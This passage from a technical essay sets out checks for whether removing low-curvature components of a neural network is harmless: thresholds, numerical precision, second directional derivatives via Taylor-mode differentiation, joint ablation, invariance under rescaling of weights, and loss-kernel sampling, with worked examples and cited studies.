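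Thresholds produce irregular ratios. In the ReLU example with inputs spread between 1/3 and 4/3, the ratios are 36, 12, 9.3 and 8.6, approaching 8. A ratio of 8 for each halving of t means the loss grows as t³, which cannot happen at a minimum of a smooth loss. For the GELU neuron whose bias of −8 keeps it off, the first two ratios are about 360 and 1,500. With a ReLU and a single input, the loss can be 1 at t = 1 and exactly zero at t = 1/2, so a scan that starts at t = 1/2 misses the damage.

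Rounding limits how short the steps can be. In single precision, outputs of size 1 have errors of roughly 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, so a squared difference below about 10⁻¹² is noise and the ratios drift towards 1. The bfloat16 format, common for language models, keeps only eight significant bits, so subtracting a thousandth of a weight leaves the weight unchanged. The loss is then zero because the network is still the same.

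All the measurements should also use the same inputs. If a component matters for one token in 100,000 and we draw a fresh batch of 100,000 tokens each time, about 37% of the batches contain no such token, and the ratios are meaningless. A fixed batch avoids this, but the check still can't detect damage on inputs outside it.

The closest published scan of a language model uses random directions. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models perform almost identically up to some distance from the trained weights and quickly lose all their capabilities beyond it. For Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, a statistical test showed with 99% confidence that over 90% of directions have this shape at a noise scale of 0.01. This resembles a threshold, but a quartic loss could produce the same plot, because a benchmark score can stay constant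 while the outputs change. Random directions are also weak evidence about a component chosen for its low curvature. The curvature along a random direction is, on average, the mean of all the Hessian's eigenvalues, and a few steep directions dominate that mean.

### The second derivative of the outputs

The quartic coefficient, ¼·mean‖q‖², requires only q, the second derivative of the outputs along the line to θ* − c. Forward-mode automatic differentiation runs the network while tracking each intermediate value and its rate of change along Δ, so it returns both the outputs and JΔ. Applying it again to the program that computes JΔ gives q.

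For f = abx at a = 2 and b = 0.5, the displacement that removes the tangent component is Δ = (−1.765, 0.441). The first application gives

JΔ = (Δ_a·b + a·Δ_b)x = (−0.882 + 0.882)x = 0.

The second differentiates this expression along Δ again:

q = 2Δ_aΔ_b·x = −1.557x.

With the mean of x² equal to 1, ¼ · 1.557² = 0.606, which is the real loss from the removal.

Nesting the procedure repeats work. In *Learning Differential Equations that are Easy to Solve*, Kelly, Johnson and colleagues (2020) point out that the computation needed for K nested derivatives grows exponentially with K. They instead use Taylor mode, which tracks a truncated Taylor series for every intermediate number and needs computation that grows at most as K². In their experiments it cut the running time by a factor of ten even for third derivatives. If two factors have Taylor coefficients z₀, z₁, z₂ and w₀, w₁, w₂, the t²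 coefficient of their product is z₀w₂ + z₁w₁ + z₂w₀. For ab, only the middle term is non-zero, and it equals −1.765 × 0.441 = −0.778. This is half of the −1.557 above because the series contains (t²/2)·q.

Software for this exists. *Stochastic Taylor Derivative Estimator* (2024) includes code for the Python library JAX that computes a second directional derivative in one function call. *Collapsing Taylor Mode Automatic Differentiation* (2025) describes the method for a path through a network's inputs, and the same rules apply to a path through its weights. *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Jordan and Broderick, 2019) uses high-order derivatives along directions in parameter space to predict how a statistical model would change if it were refit on reweighted data. It computes these derivatives without storing large arrays of them.

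One run gives JΔ and q separately for every input. From these we get the quadratic estimate, the quartic coefficient and the crossover distance, and can see whether the inputs whose loss rises after a removal have high curvature or none. High curvature on a few inputs supports the rare-use explanation.

A small q is weaker evidence than a large one, because q misses thresholds and the sixth-power growth in loss when three layers are redundant. These errors can be found by halving the step, because L(t)/t⁴ should be close to the quartic coefficient wherever the quartic term dominates. For the GELU neuron at t = 1/4, L(t)/t⁴ is about 0.004, thousands of times the quartic coefficient of about 10⁻⁶.

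None of the studies cited so far computes q for a component of a language model, although the calculation should require a manageable amount of compute for any component worth testing individually.

### Removing several components at once

If JΔ is zero for each of two components, it is also zero for their sum, so the quadratic estimate for removing both is zero. Any increase in loss from removing both comes from higher-order terms or thresholds. In general, q for the sum is q₁₁ + 2q₁₂ + q₂₂, so one more run on the pair gives the interaction q₁₂, which the individual runs don't measure.

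Combinations are difficult to test because there are so many. A hundred components have 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 10³⁰ subsets, but we can often avoid testing all of them. Suppose two of 1,000 components are redundant with each other and the rest are unimportant. Removing all 1,000 raises the loss. We put the components in any order and use binary search to find the shortest initial stretch whose removal raises the loss. The last component in that stretch belongs to the pair. With that component removed, a second binary search finds its partner. The two searches take about 20 forward passes, while testing every pair would take 499,500.

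The search assumes that removing more components never reduces the damage, which fails for components that cancel each other.

The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) notes that pruning methods which remove several weights in one step assume that the correlations between those weights are negligible. In *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020), Laurent, Ballas and colleagues call choosing which weights to remove a combinatorial problem that is intractable even for small networks. They pruned three image classifiers in up to 140 rounds and re-estimated the importance of the remaining weights after each round. More rounds sharply reduced the change in training loss. When they used Optimal Brain Damage in a single round with no limit on the step size, all five runs diverged. They also note that pruning studies almost never report how much pruning changed the loss, so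 readers can't tell whether pruning with a better model of the loss changes the loss less.

Re-estimation catches some misleading zeros. In f = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), both weights score zero at first. After we remove a, the estimate for removing b rises to 1, which is correct. Re-estimation doesn't help with the ReLU example in which two weights of 1.5 keep a neuron off, because the estimate for the second weight stays at zero after we remove the first. Laurent and colleagues also added a multiple of each weight's square to its score, which would protect large weights whose zero scores are misleading. This often reduced the loss further, particularly on the image networks.

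Joint ablation is the check with the most evidence from language models, since both Goodfire's edit and the adversarial search on the 67-million-parameter model removed many components at once. But only Goodfire's researchers chose components by curvature, and they did not compare the damage with a quadratic estimate. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), which prunes weights to study why models give in to users' wrong suggestions, warns that two weights with small individual scores may have a large joint effect, and that removing only a few weights doesn't guarantee that higher-order terms are small. It raises both points as cautions about its own method and doesn't measure either effect.

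### Rescaling the weights

This check changes the weights without changing the network's function, for example by rescaling its ReLU neurons. Matveev and colleagues show that if D is the diagonal matrix of scaling factors, the behavioural Hessian H becomes D⁻¹HD⁻¹, which has the same rank but generally different eigenvalues.

A small but nonzero curvature can be an artefact of how the weights are scaled. In f = abx with a = b = 1, the second derivative of the loss with respect to a is 2. After rescaling to a = 100 and b = 0.01, it is 0.0002, and a method with a fixed curvature cutoff might discard a. Removing a raises the loss by 1 in both networks. The quadratic estimate of that increase, ½hw², where h is the curvature and w is the weight, also equals 1 in both, so this rescaling can change a ranking by curvature but not one by the quadratic estimate.

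If a component lies exactly along a degenerate direction, we have to run the decomposition again on the rescaled network, remove whatever now has a predicted effect of zero, and measure the loss. Recomputing the estimate isn't enough. For the tangent component of f = abx, the estimate is zero at every scaling, so only the measured loss can show that removing the component does harm.

Language models rarely use plain ReLU neurons, but their weights can also be rescaled without changing the output. In the gated MLP that computes D(σ(Px) ⊙ Ux), where D is now the down projection, we can multiply a row of U by r and divide the matching column of D by r. We can get the K-FAC factors for the rescaled network by multiplying rows and columns of the old factors, so we have to recompute the eigenvectors but don't need new data. None of the studies cited so far reports running this test on a language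 model.

Redundant paths and thresholds can survive every rescaling, so a component that passes may still be costly to remove.

The result can also depend on where removal moves the weights. When Matveev and colleagues reset the discarded directions of their student networks to the initial weights instead of zero, the number of directions needed grew faster with width once the students were larger than the teacher, though it still clearly levelled off.

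Some measurements avoid the scaling problem. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) estimates the volume of the region reachable from the trained weights along straight lines on which the loss stays below a threshold. The estimate requires only random changes to the weights and forward passes. In the paper's example of two networks that differ by a rescaling between layers, the volumes were identical. A rescaling maps straight lines to straight lines, and it preserves volume when the two layers have equally many weights. But a volume combines all directions, so it can't show that removing a particular component is harmless.

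### Sampling nearby weights

The remaining check replaces one chosen displacement with many random ones. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, draw weights from the same kind of density as Lau and colleagues' estimator of λ, in which β controls the penalty on a high loss and γ the pull towards θ*. At each sample, Adam and colleagues record the loss ℓ on every input separately. The loss kernel is the covariance of these losses for two inputs z and z′:

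K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; θ), ℓ(z′; θ)].

A high value means that the same weight changes tend to raise the loss on both inputs. The calculation doesn't use the Hessian. The parameter β acts like 1/ε, so a smaller β lets the samples reach higher losses.

The samples move every weight at once, so they include joint changes that testing one component at a time misses. Along any one direction where the loss is nearly flat, their typical displacement is 1/√γ. Adam and colleagues used γ = 4,000 for their main image-classifier experiment, which gives a displacement of 0.016. In the one-weight example with its crossover at 0.1, the quartic term at that distance is only 2.5% of the quadratic one, so it would barely affect the samples. In a network with a million weights, the samples could lie about 16 from θ* in total, but that distance is spread over a million directions, while an ablation moves the whole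 length of a component in a single direction.

Adam and colleagues prove that if two tasks use entirely separate weights, the covariance between their losses is zero. They first tested the kernel on a two-layer transformer trained on modular addition and modular division. Covariances between the tasks were close to zero, and those within a task were much larger.

They then applied the kernel to Inception-v1, an image classifier. In one experiment, they gave 1,000 training images wrong labels. The average variance of the loss on these images was 2.14, against 1.11 for the others. This supports Goodfire's premise that memorised examples are individually sensitive to changes in the weights. The changes tested were small, though, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of removing weights entirely.

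The results also depend on the settings. At low γ, the kernel grouped images mainly by colour, and at high γ by category. Noise in the final layer's weights can make the losses on all images with the same label rise and fall together. On an untrained network, ten sampling steps were enough to recover every label, so a high covariance doesn't prove that the network has learned anything. Computing the kernel for the image classifier took three hours on four A100 GPUs. Adam and colleagues suggest language models for future work.

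Hoogland and colleagues used this kind of sampling to estimate λ during the training of a small language model. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measure how far the weights can move in random directions before the KL divergence from the original network reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.01 nats, they estimate that a random draw from the initial distribution has about a one in 10 to the power of 360 million chance of landing in the region around Pythia 31M, a small language model. Purely random directions almost always underestimate the region's size enormously because they rarely line up with its flattest directions, so Scherlis and Belrose use curvature information to sample flat directions more often.

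Scherlis and Belrose measure how far the weights can move in a given direction before the loss reaches a threshold, and the same measurement would work for a single component. For the loss 0.01w² + w⁴ and a threshold of 0.01, the quadratic estimate predicts that the weight can move a distance of 1, but the loss reaches the threshold at 0.31. If the measured distance exceeds the component's length, the loss stays below the threshold all the way to removal. In some networks, Scherlis and Belrose found directions in which the loss never reaches the threshold, including input weights for pixels that no image in the validation set uses, so those predicted zeros are real, at least on that data.
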